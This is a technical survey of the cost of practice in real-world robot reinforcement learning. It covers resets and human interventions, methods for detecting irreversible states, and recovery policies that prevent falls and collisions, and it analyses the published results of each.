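Resets can take up most of an experiment even when few attempts fail. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues, 2020), a four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch in about 130 episodes of 20 seconds. That is roughly 40 minutes of movement, but the experiment took about two hours. A scripted routine put the robot into its starting pose before each episode, and a person turned it around whenever it ran out of floor. The robot practised for about a third of the time, and the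 gap between episodes averaged a little over half a minute.

In another experiment, the same robot learned six skills together: walking forwards, walking backwards and lifting each of its four feet. This took 225 episodes and about five hours, and the robot was moving for about three of them. The gap between episodes was still around half a minute, but the episodes were twice as long, so the share of time spent moving rose to 60 per cent. Hafner and colleagues estimate that learning the skills one at a time would have taken 460 episodes and ten hours.

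### A ledger of what practice costs

Failures cause wear and take up human attention as well as robot time. Gao and colleagues recommend counting robot-hours and human-hours together with the cost of failed attempts, and comparing the total with the number of successes. The number of interventions matters as well as their length, because someone who has to help every few minutes can do little else. In one of the best cases the survey describes, an automated system for testing robot arms ran about 850 attempts in a day with only three human interventions. Its builders started using learned resets only after the resets worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

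Telrandhe and Sharma measured all three costs on an SO-101, a small arm they built from 3D-printed parts and hobby-grade motors. Two policies learned from demonstrations. One places a cube in a tray and the other retrieves it, so each task sets up the other. A program uses a camera image to decide whether the cube is on the marked part of the table, in the tray or somewhere else.

After every attempt, the system adds a row to a *cost ledger*. The row gives the task, the result, the duration, the joint travel and the number of human interventions so far. Joint travel serves as a rough measure of wear:

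d = Σ | q(τ, j) − q(τ − 1, j) |

Here q(τ, j) is the angle of joint j at time step τ, and the sum runs over all joints and time steps. A joint that swings 30 degrees and back adds 60 degrees to the sum. Telrandhe and Sharma have not yet compared this measure with motor current or temperature, so its relation to real wear is uncertain.

In an early ten-minute session, the arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts, but the failures took up 56 per cent of the time the policies were running. At the end, the retrieve policy failed twice in a row, each time hovering one or two centimetres above the cube. The program had no rule for giving up, so it would have kept trying indefinitely, at 48 seconds per attempt.

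Telrandhe and Sharma then compared two rules:

- Under the *feasibility rule*, the arm attempts whichever task the cube's position allows, and calls a person only if the cube is outside both areas.
- Under the *retry limit*, it also calls a person after two failures in a row. This is a simple version of the rule that Eysenbach and colleagues use, in which the robot asks for a hard reset after N failed returns.

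The policies did not learn during the comparison. The session clock stopped while a person was helping, which kept human time separate from robot time. In all, the arm ran for 51 minutes.

| | Feasibility rule | Retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 30.9 minutes | 20.1 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
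| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

Execution time excludes homing and waiting for the camera program, which together took up another quarter of the robot's time under both rules. An arm that never failed would still have had this overhead.

The retry limit caused little of the extra human time, although it looks worse on every measure. Of the 10.4 seconds per success, 2.5 went on setting up the sessions and 7.1 on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. The other 0.8 seconds went on stops that a person had to deal with only because of the retry limit. One 130-second repair accounts for about six of the 10.4 seconds.

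The retry limit saved no robot time because a failure did not make the next attempt any more likely to fail. The arm placed the cube successfully in 8 of the 13 attempts straight after a failed placement (62 per cent), compared with 28 of 47 overall (60 per cent). Excluding retries that followed a human reset, the figure is 6 of 10. Long runs of failures were also rare. Under the feasibility rule, the arm never failed more than twice in a row, so a limit of two could prevent almost nothing.

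Of the 19 failed placements, 11 ended sooner than a typical successful one, usually because the gripper released the cube and it landed beside the tray. Another seven ran close to the 48-second maximum.

Five sessions are too few to show which rule is better. If the rules made no difference to success, a gap at least as large as the one between 79 and 66 per cent would appear about one time in five (p = 0.21). Every session under the feasibility rule had a higher success rate than every session under the retry limit, which would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to divide five sessions into groups of three and two. Five of the six interventions under the retry limit came from one session. Telrandhe and Sharma also had to refit part of the arm's wrist after the first two sessions. The retry limit stopped the arm only three times, too few to explain much of the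 gap in success rates. The full plan is 20 sessions per rule.

### When a retry is worth its time

A short calculation shows when a retry limit can help. Let T be the length of an attempt, s the chance that the next retry succeeds, D the time it takes to get help, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds after a reset. If the robot calls for help now, the average time to its next success is D + T/p, because it needs 1/p attempts on average. If it tries once more first, it spends T, and with probability 1 − s it still has to call for help. The retry saves time on average if

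s > T / (D + T/p)

Suppose an attempt takes 25 seconds and succeeds 60 per cent of the time after a reset. If help takes nine seconds, retrying without it is worthwhile only if the retry has at least a 49 per cent chance of success. If help takes five minutes, 7 per cent is enough. A designer who values a person's time more highly than the robot's can give the help time more weight, which lowers the threshold further.

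In the SO-101 sessions, the robot was as likely to succeed after a failure as after a reset, so the condition held for every retry. Repeated failures are a reason to call for help only if they suggest that something is wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot is stuck and cannot succeed, and otherwise each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success. Each failure then makes it more likely that the robot is stuck.

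| Failures in a row | Chance that the robot is stuck | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54% |
| 1 | 22% | 47% |
| 2 | 41% | 35% |
| 3 | 63% | 22% |
| 4 | 81% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 5% |

The robot should call for help after the first failure if help takes nine seconds, but wait until the fifth if it takes five minutes. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore say that N, the number of failures before the robot calls for help, should depend on the cost of a hard reset.

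On the SO-101, the camera program already detected when the cube was out of reach, which was the most obvious way for the robot to get stuck. The retrieve policy failed repeatedly from one position in the early session. Telrandhe and Sharma then retrained it with 25 more demonstrations that began from failures, and it succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts in the later comparison. A retry limit could be more useful on a robot whose failures come in streaks.

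Telrandhe and Sharma propose to replace the fixed limit with a *cost-aware scheduler*, a program that chooses the next action by comparing its likely benefit with its price. It would maximize

E[ Σ ( G − λₜ t − λ_d d − λₕ h ) ]

where G is the benefit of an attempt, t its duration, d its joint travel and h the number of human interventions. The three weights λ express how much the operator cares about each cost. If the policies are fixed, G is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If they are learning, G is the improvement in skill, which is harder to estimate. The scheduler could attempt a task, move the cube to a better starting position or ask for help.

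This scheduler has not yet run on the arm, and the policy for moving the cube does not exist yet. Telrandhe and Sharma have only applied a simplified version of the decision rule to the recorded attempts. They counted a success as a gain of 50 seconds of robot time and a call for help as a loss of 8.8 seconds, multiplied by a weight for human attention. With a weight of 1, the rule would trigger a call only if a reset raised the chance of success by at least about 18 percentage points. A reset appeared to lower the chance slightly at all ten decision points, so the rule never triggered a call, even when the weight was as low as 0.05.

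It would therefore have skipped both unnecessary stops that the retry limit caused. But on these recordings it makes the same choices as the feasibility rule, so showing an advantage over that rule would require a task in which some states are much more likely than others to lead to failure.

### Learning to recognize a stuck robot

A robot that can recognize an irreversible state can call for help without first failing several times. Xie and colleagues developed a method for this called PAINT (*proactive agent interventions*). It trains a neural network classifier to estimate whether the robot could still recover from its current state, using examples that a person has labelled as reversible or irreversible.

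Once the robot enters an irreversible state, it stays in one until help arrives. The person therefore only has to find the first irreversible state, rather than label every state, which would take far too long. PAINT finds it by binary search, which halves the range of possible states with each question.

Suppose a robot arm pushes a mug off a table, and the recording has 16 states. The mug falls at state 11, but the program is not given this information.

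1. The program asks about state 8. The mug is still on the table, so states 1 to 8 are all reversible.
2. It asks about state 12. The mug is on the floor, so states 12 to 16 are all irreversible.
3. It asks about state 10, which is reversible.
4. It asks about state 11, which is irreversible and must therefore be the first.

Four answers are enough to label all 16 states, and a recording of 100,000 states needs at most 17. The person gives these answers when resetting the robot, so labelling causes no extra interruptions.

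PAINT uses the labels in two ways. If an action leads to an irreversible state, the critic's target for that action becomes

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

which is the endless penalty that Thomas and colleagues use for unsafe states, set just below the lowest possible reward per step. For states without labels yet, the program weights this target by the classifier's estimate. The robot also calls for help as soon as the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 0.5.

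While it waits, the robot can make a fixed number of random movements to give the classifier more examples of irreversible states. When Xie and colleagues left this step out in a simulated maze with trenches, where the robot could fall in, the robot learned less efficiently.

PAINT was tested only in simulation. It needed 80 resets in a task where an arm had to put a mug in the right place and 124 in one where it had to insert a peg. That is about 100 interventions in three million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At 50 steps a second, three million steps would take almost 17 hours, with a call for help about every eight minutes on average. The calls became less frequent as training went on.

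A method can need few resets and still fail to learn. MEDAL, which learns to return to states from demonstrations but has no rule for requesting help, used only ten resets in these tests and made no real progress on the tasks. PAINT needed far more help when failures were harder to avoid. It required about 750 resets for a simulated two-legged runner that could flip onto its back. A version that always received correct information about whether the runner had flipped over needed about as many, so the difficulty was mainly in learning to run without falling.

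| Task | Labels that PAINT used | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | 8,748 | about 750 |

Labelling also takes a person's time. If each state takes five seconds to judge, labelling for the peg task takes almost three hours, while 124 one-minute resets take about two hours. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that thousands of labels are still a lot and suggest requesting them only for states where the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

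The classifier can also be wrong. In the maze, it labelled everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the robot could have returned. This did no harm because the robot had no reason to visit those places, but in other tasks it could lead to unnecessary calls for help. If irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misjudge them and delay the next call. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the robot can lose through such errors, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the estimated probabilities gives a limit of at least 200, although no policy can get more than 100.

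ThriftyDAgger, which Gao and colleagues describe, hands control to a person before the robot is stuck. It does so when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do or when a learned estimate of the risk of failure is high. The thresholds depend on how much supervision is available. The robot takes over again once its proposed action agrees with the person's and the risk has fallen far enough. Ten people tested the method by supervising simulated robots while playing a memory game, and both the robots and the people did better than with the next-best methods.

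### When a person steps in without being asked

A robot can also waste time without being stuck. It might press a memory module against the edge of a slot for a minute, with nothing broken or out of reach. The useful-time formula counts this minute as running time, although the robot learns little from it.

In HIL-SERL, a widely used method for training robot arms, a person watches the arm and steers it out of trouble. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations, and the task policy learns from both. According to *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, people commonly step in because the critic overrates actions that move the arm away from the object, or because normal exploration brings the arm up against an obstacle.

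People vary in how well they help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but only 52 to 70 per cent of their corrections were better than the robot's own action.

The timing of help also affects learning. According to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), it is often better to let the robot explore an uncertain situation by itself, within safety limits, than to correct it frequently. In the paper's procedure, the operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out, and demonstrates the whole task again only after five failed episodes in a row.

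Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, automate most of this work. A network estimates the robot's progress as a value V, which rises from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at the end. The program then calculates how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

R = (1 − V) Σ γᵣⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago, the sum covers the last few steps, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. If ε is 0.02 and the robot has made no progress for five steps, R without the γᵣ weighting is 0.07 at V = 0.3 and 0.01 at V = 0.9. A brief setback near the end of a task is therefore less likely to trigger an intervention than a long stall near the start.

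When R is high enough, a second policy takes over from the task policy. The program searches stored interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a more promising state that the robot reached later in that attempt. The second policy then steers the arm towards that state.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a UR7e, an industrial arm, with five tasks that included inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The successor by Lin and colleagues used the same type of arm and five tasks, three of which Deng and colleagues had also used.

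| Test | Method | Success of finished policy | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| June 2026 | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October 2026 | HIL-SERL | 84% | 54.0% |
| October 2026 | AutoSERL | 74% | 14.3% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene | 84% | 18.8% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

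In the June test, the drop in human control is more convincing than the rise in success. Each finished policy made 20 attempts per task, so 81 and 88 per cent differ by only seven attempts in 100. The figures are also hard to compare across the two tests. On the whiteboard-wiping task with HIL-SERL, people controlled the arm for 31 per cent of the steps in June but 63 per cent in October.

UniIntervene's rules for stepping in are fixed before training starts on a task. It may therefore continue to help a robot that no longer needs it, or lack a way out of failures that its store does not contain. UniIntervene++ learns during training when to step in and when to hand back control. It chooses between three controllers:

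- the task policy
- a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration
- a program for the task that combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper, with camera estimates of where the objects are.

A learned value function predicts how well each option will turn out. The calculation subtracts a penalty for using either of the two helpers and another for taking a long time, so the robot uses help only when it improves the result enough to offset the penalties. The cost-aware scheduler for the SO-101 makes a similar trade-off, although this method's penalties do not include human time.

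If the helpers are reliable, the system may use them so often that it never measures how good the task policy has become. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly runs the task policy for a period without automatic help. If the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, later periods are longer. As the arm learned to move a ring, the task policy's share of the control time rose from 36 to 91 per cent, and its success rate in separate tests rose from 0 to 88 per cent.

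Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. People controlled less than 1 per cent of the steps on average, mostly early in training when the robot was about to do something unsafe. The two automatic helpers controlled about 55 per cent, so the robot did not get less help overall. These figures leave out the time people spent watching. In the ring task, a person controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of the 131 minutes, but someone had to be ready to take over throughout.

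Much of the human work also takes place before training. Lin and colleagues tested their system with parts removed on two tasks. Without the task program, the policy never succeeded, the same result as training with no help at all. Without the controller that follows the demonstration, it still succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. Choosing between all three options at random with fixed probabilities gave a success rate of 75 per cent on the ring task and 80 per cent on towel folding, compared with 88 and 85 per cent for the full system. Learning when to intervene therefore added 5 to 13 percentage points, much less than having a program that could already do parts of the task.

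## Recovery policies that take over before a violation

The automatic helpers in the previous section act once a robot has stalled, which is too late to prevent a fall or a collision. A recovery policy has to take control while the robot can still avoid the violation. The program must therefore predict violations and have a rule for what the task policy should learn from steps that the recovery policy controlled.

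### A critic that estimates danger

In Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues proposed in 2020, the prediction comes from a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely a state and action are to lead to a violation. Its value for state sₜ and action aₜ is

Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ_risk E[ Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ]

The cost cₜ is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so Q_risk is 1 there. In any other state, Q_risk is its average value one step later, multiplied by a risk discount γ_risk between 0 and 1. If γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability that the episode will end in a violation. A smaller γ_risk gives later violations less weight.

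At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the program compares the action's estimated risk with a threshold, ε_risk. If the risk is at or below the threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one. The task policy can regain control as early as the next step. The recovery policy only has to bring the robot to a nearby low-risk state, whereas the reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues has to return it to a starting state.

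One of the simulated tasks used a risk discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. If the proposed action is certain to lead to a violation k steps later, its risk is 0.8ᵏ.

| Steps until a certain violation | Risk | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | recovery policy |
| 5 | 0.33 | recovery policy |
| 6 | 0.26 | task policy |
| 7 | 0.21 | task policy |

An uncertain violation has to be closer to trigger the switch. If it might happen on the next step, its probability must exceed 37.5 per cent. For a test on a surgical robot, the team used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. With these settings, a certain violation again triggers the switch from five steps away but not from six. However, a 10 per cent chance of a violation on the next step is now enough.

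Discounting also lowers the risk estimate for a violation that is certain but several steps away. The critic estimates risk with both policies acting together, so a violation is certain only if the recovery policy, as trained so far, cannot prevent it. Suppose an action makes a crash unavoidable six steps later. If the discounted risk is still just below the threshold, the robot carries out the action. One step later the risk passes the threshold, but by then the recovery policy cannot help. A higher discount factor lets the critic flag such violations earlier, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, the high estimates spread so widely around obstacles that the critic could hardly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

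### Learning from recorded violations

The critic cannot learn to predict violations without examples of them, so Thananjeyan and colleagues train it and the recovery policy on recordings that contain violations before the task policy starts training. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, a simple controller moved the gripper towards its target and added random noise to the movement near the target, which sometimes toppled a block.

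The recovery policy learns to choose low-risk actions in one of two ways. In the *model-free* version, a network learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the *model-based* version, the program learns to predict the robot's movements, compares many sequences of actions, and picks one with a low total risk. The model-based version did much better in the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

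The task policy learns from the reward alone, but its data need correcting when the recovery policy overrides its action. Suppose the task policy proposes driving towards a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot left instead. If the program stored the left turn as the action, the task policy wouldn't learn what happens when it proposes driving at the wall. The program therefore stores the proposed action with what happened after the left turn, a step known as *relabelling*. In the task policy's data, "drive at the wall" becomes an action that turns the robot left, as if the recovery policy were part of the environment.

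Without relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded at lifting a block in simulation. Skipping the pretraining also hurt performance a lot. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining hurt it much less.

As a side effect of relabelling, the task policy's data contain the rescue instead of the crash, so the policy learns to avoid proposing dangerous actions only if the rescue reduces its reward.

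### What the ratio of successes to violations hides

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated settings. In three of them, a point-shaped robot crosses two obstacle courses and a maze, and in a fourth it finds its way through a maze using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper lifts a red block from among others without tipping any of them by 15 degrees, and in one of these it also has to avoid a moving arm. They compared methods by

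(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1)

Over ten runs per method, Recovery RL achieved a ratio of task successes to constraint violations 2 to 20 times higher than the next-best method. The comparison included Lagrangian methods and a fixed penalty.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to use low-resolution camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within two millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The ratio was three times higher than for the next-best method. But the test included only two other methods, a Lagrangian one and one that ignored the constraint, and each had only three runs.

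Very different results can produce the same ratio.

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 99 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot in the first row has practised a lot and may need 99 resets, while the one in the second has hardly practised. A robot that never moves gets the same ratio as one that fails as often as it succeeds. The ratio also depends on the length of training, because every further success raises it once violations stop. A collision that takes an hour to repair counts the same as one that takes a second.

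The separate counts are more informative. Recovery RL was among the safest methods in all six simulated settings. It also roughly matched or exceeded the next-best method's success rate, except in the task with the moving arm.

The ratio also leaves out the violations in the pretraining data. The recordings for each simulated task contained between 363 and 3,466 violating states, and those for the surgical robot contained 649 in 6,000 steps. If each of the 649 was a separate collision that took a minute to clear up, the clearing up would have taken almost 11 hours. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that violations under human supervision are easier to control than those of a learning robot, and that recordings from other tasks could also be used. Every method with a safety critic received the same recordings, so the comparison between those methods is fair, but the unconstrained learner needed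 none. Much less data may be enough, since the block-lifting task still went well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. At the same rate of violations, 1,000 steps would include only about 18 violating states.

In the two mazes and the simpler block task, the recovery policy was already in control during 58 to 98 per cent of the remaining violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a program could call a person at that point. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger.

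### Predicting falls with a model of the robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the safety critic with rules and a simplified physics model. The recovery policy takes over when a four-legged robot enters a *trigger set* of states close to a fall. In simulation, a state was in this set if the torso tilted by more than 15 degrees, the body was too high or too low, or the robot moved sideways or rolled too fast.

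The rule for returning control is stricter. The recovery policy hands control back only when the physics model predicts that the robot would stay outside the trigger set for the next few steps under the task policy. This prevents control from switching back and forth at the edge of the set. The program relabels actions as in Recovery RL, but it also subtracts 1 from the reward for each step under the recovery policy to discourage behavior that triggers recovery.

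In simulation, the robot learned an energy-saving walk, a catwalk with its feet close together, a balance on two diagonal legs, and a pace in which the legs on each side move together. On average, it fell 48.6 per cent less often than with the comparison methods and earned similar or higher rewards. The table shows results for the catwalk, where each predicted step covers 0.016 seconds.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
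|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Prediction of 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Prediction of 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 steps with the strictest trigger set | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Predicting a third of a second ahead cut falls by 63 per cent and reduced reward only slightly. The strictest trigger set prevented fewer falls and lowered reward by more than half. Recovery RL had the most falls, although its recovery policy was in use far more often. Yang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining: the critic learned from a policy that sought out violations, so the critic misjudged the risk for an ordinary learner.

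The hardware tests used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kilograms. It did not fall in 45 minutes of practising the energy-saving walk or in 29 minutes of the catwalk. In 28 minutes of balancing on two legs, starting from a policy trained in simulation, it fell fewer than five times. These times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper gives the total hardware time as 115. By the end, the walk used 34 per cent less energy than a normal trot, and the catwalk placed the feet 40.9 per cent closer together than usual.

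The 2018 Minitaur needed hundreds of human interventions in a run of similar length, but it had to learn every leg movement from scratch. The A1's task policy only adjusted features of the gait such as the stepping frequency, and a conventional controller calculated the motor commands. The hardware test omitted the prediction step because it required too much computation. Instead, the recovery policy kept control for one second at a time. This policy was also a conventional controller, because that worked better on the real robot than a learned one.

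A low number of falls can also mean that the task policy gets little practice. The recovery policy's share of the steps dropped from 20 per cent to almost none in the energy-saving walk, but only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent in the two-legged balance. Recovery RL also avoided falls in the first round of catwalk training on the A1, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6 per cent of the steps, compared with 6.8 per cent for the method by Yang and colleagues.

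### Why another controller's actions distort learning

Recovery RL uses off-policy learning. Many walking robots learn with on-policy methods instead, especially *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which assume that the policy chose every action in the data itself. After an attempt τ, such a method changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

( Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ) r(τ)

Here ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and r(τ) is the discounted reward of the whole attempt. Actions followed by high rewards therefore become more likely.

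The logarithm gives each action a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the task policy chooses it, so an action with a probability of 1 per cent has a weight of 100. This is correct when the task policy makes its own choices, because the action then occurs only once in 100 visits to the state, which cancels the weight. But a recovery policy may choose that action on every visit, and if the program credits those choices to the task policy, they count 100 times too much.

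The usual correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action. This fails if the recovery policy is deterministic, always giving the same command in the same state, because motor commands are continuous and a single exact command has no probability density to divide by. If the recovery policy is partly random, the ratio exists but can vary enormously. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured update variances up to 13 orders of magnitude greater than with their own solution.

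Their solution is to leave out the steps that the recovery policy controlled. Let R be a *safe region* of states close to a normal posture. The task policy acts inside R, and the recovery policy acts outside it. If J_mix is the expected reward when the two share control in this way, the theorem is

∇J_mix(θ) = E[ ( Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ) r(τ) ], with the sum only over steps where sₜ is in R

The program can find the direction that improves the joint result by adjusting only the actions the task policy chose. The reward r(τ) still covers the whole attempt, so an action that led to a long rescue gets less credit.

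The proof starts from the probability of an attempt, which is the product of four parts: the probabilities of the starting state, the task policy's actions, the recovery policy's actions, and the robot's physical responses. Changing θ affects only the task policy's probabilities, so the other three parts drop out of the derivative. The program therefore doesn't need the recovery policy's probabilities, and the recovery policy can be deterministic.

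The theorem requires that the recovery policy does not depend on θ and that the state alone determines when it takes over. Recovery RL does not meet the second condition because its critic also takes the proposed action as input, so changing θ changes how often the recovery policy takes over. The theorem does not cover filters that correct individual unsafe actions, for the same reason.

Daneshmand and colleagues also describe relabelling as a source of bias in on-policy learning, which seems too strong. If the recovery policy is fixed and counts as part of the environment, the task policy chooses every proposal, and the ordinary formula is correct even when the switch depends on the proposal. Once the recovery policy has control, further proposals don't affect the robot. If the state alone determines the switch, the terms for those further proposals therefore average to zero, so leaving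 them out only removes noise.

### What SafeExplorer does with the rescues

SafeExplorer adds three more changes to PPO. In one, the safe region starts small and grows during training, so the recovery policy takes over often at first and less often later. The other two concern what the robot learns when the recovery policy takes over.

When the recovery policy takes over in state sₜ and returns control k steps later, the critic's target for sₜ is γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ), the value of the state in which the task policy resumes, discounted over the k steps of the rescue. With γ = 0.99, a five-step rescue preserves 95 per cent of that value and a 159-step rescue only 20 per cent, which creates a strong incentive to avoid states that lead to long rescues. If the rescue fails, the target is the discounted reward of the final step.

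The task policy also learns to imitate the recovery policy, but only from rescues that ended back in the safe region. The imitation deliberately adds a little bias to the update so that the task policy learns what to do outside that region.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, a four-legged robot; and the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives averages over ten runs.

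| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO alone | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Rescues that failed | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| Steps spent training the recovery policy | 5 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| Falls while training the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction with those falls included | 21 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

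SafeExplorer's rewards matched or exceeded those of PPO. Ant was the hardest case, because its recovery policy was trained with a heavy penalty on strong motor commands and could not always correct a bad posture. The average recovery took 159 steps, or eight seconds. SafeExplorer still reached the target reward in all ten runs, and the five comparison methods never did.

The theorem alone explains little of this success. The next table shows the effect of adding SafeExplorer's changes one at a time, starting from a version that includes the recovery policy's steps in the update.

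| Version | Falls on HalfCheetah | Falls on Ant | Falls on Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all steps | 165 | 4,505 | 2,844 |
| Counts only the task policy's steps | 306 | 50,011 | 972 |
| Also calculates the critic's targets for rescues | 73 | 35,481 | 926 |
| Also imitates successful rescues (SafeExplorer) | 15 | 866 | 830 |

Counting only the task policy's steps reduced falls on Go1 but made them more frequent on the other two robots. Imitation produced the largest improvement on Ant. One likely reason is that the task policy learned to stay near states from which the weak recovery policy could succeed. In a single run of each version, 91 per cent of Ant's rescues succeeded with imitation and 70 per cent without it.

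The theorem is still necessary with imitation. In a separate test on Go1, a version with imitation fell 626 times when it counted only the task policy's steps, and more than 100,000 times when it also counted the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's own.

### The price of a recovery policy

Training the recovery policies took the equivalent of 69 hours of movement for HalfCheetah, 42 for Ant and 28 for Go1. Training SafeExplorer took another 8 million steps each for HalfCheetah and Ant, and 16 million for Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore present the method as an improvement to PPO and do not claim that it makes training from scratch practical on hardware.

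Counting the falls during SafeExplorer's preparation can reverse its comparison with *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which uses a single policy and a limit on expected cost. CPO fell 838 times on Ant and 17 times on HalfCheetah, while SafeExplorer and its preparation together account for about 18,600 falls on Ant and 183 on HalfCheetah. CPO earned less than half as much reward as SafeExplorer on Ant, though, and it fell more than 37,000 times on Go1.

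The comparison matters most for a recovery policy that has to learn on hardware. Sharing one recovery policy across several training runs spreads the falls from training it over those runs. With 40 runs, the reduction in total falls rises to 200-fold for HalfCheetah, 29-fold for Ant and 18-fold for Go1.

A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On a fourth simulated robot, a two-legged walker, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and kept the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery policy on dangerous states before using it in training. In the walker experiments, that test predicted the outcome better than the reward the recovery policy earned in its own training.

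### Removing the recovery policy

Few falls in training do not show that the task policy is safe by itself, because it has never had to act alone outside the safe region. Let J be the expected reward of the task policy alone. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that

| J − J_mix | ≤ 2 r_max β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible size of the reward per step. The number β is the share of its time that the task policy would spend outside the safe region if nothing intervened, with early steps counting more because of the discount. Inside the region, removing the recovery policy changes nothing. Outside it, a different action can change the discounted future reward by at most 2r_max / (1 − γ), and the bound adds up these differences.

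With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is 20,000β. The two expected rewards can never differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if β is below 1 per cent. When β is 0.1 per cent, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 20. β is sure to stay below 1 per cent only if the task policy leaves the region no more than about once in 10,000 steps, or roughly once every three minutes at 50 steps a second.

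Nobody can measure β during training, because the recovery policy always steps in. The program can measure the share of steps on which it does so, but this may be much smaller than β. For example, if a robot leaves the region once, the recovery policy could take only five steps to bring it back, but without help the robot might fall and lie there for the rest of the episode. The bound also covers only reward, so it does not limit the number of falls.

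Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also tested the finished policies with the recovery policy switched off. On Ant, SafeExplorer's task policy fell 90 times in the evaluation and earned a reward of 3,124, while the PPO policy fell 939 times and earned 299. The task policy had clearly learned to avoid falls without the recovery policy, though not all of them. On Go1, the task policy earned less without the recovery policy than with it, and late in training the recovery policy still controlled about 5 per cent of the steps. Daneshmand and colleagues intend to keep the recovery policy as a permanent backup.

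### When a robot learns mostly from rescues

Imitating rescues teaches the task policy to manage without the recovery policy, but too much imitation can make it perform worse. SafeExplorer gives imitation a weight of only 0.001. When Daneshmand and colleagues raised the weight to 1 on Ant, the average reward dropped from 2,936 to 1,010 and the average number of falls rose from 423 to 7,738.

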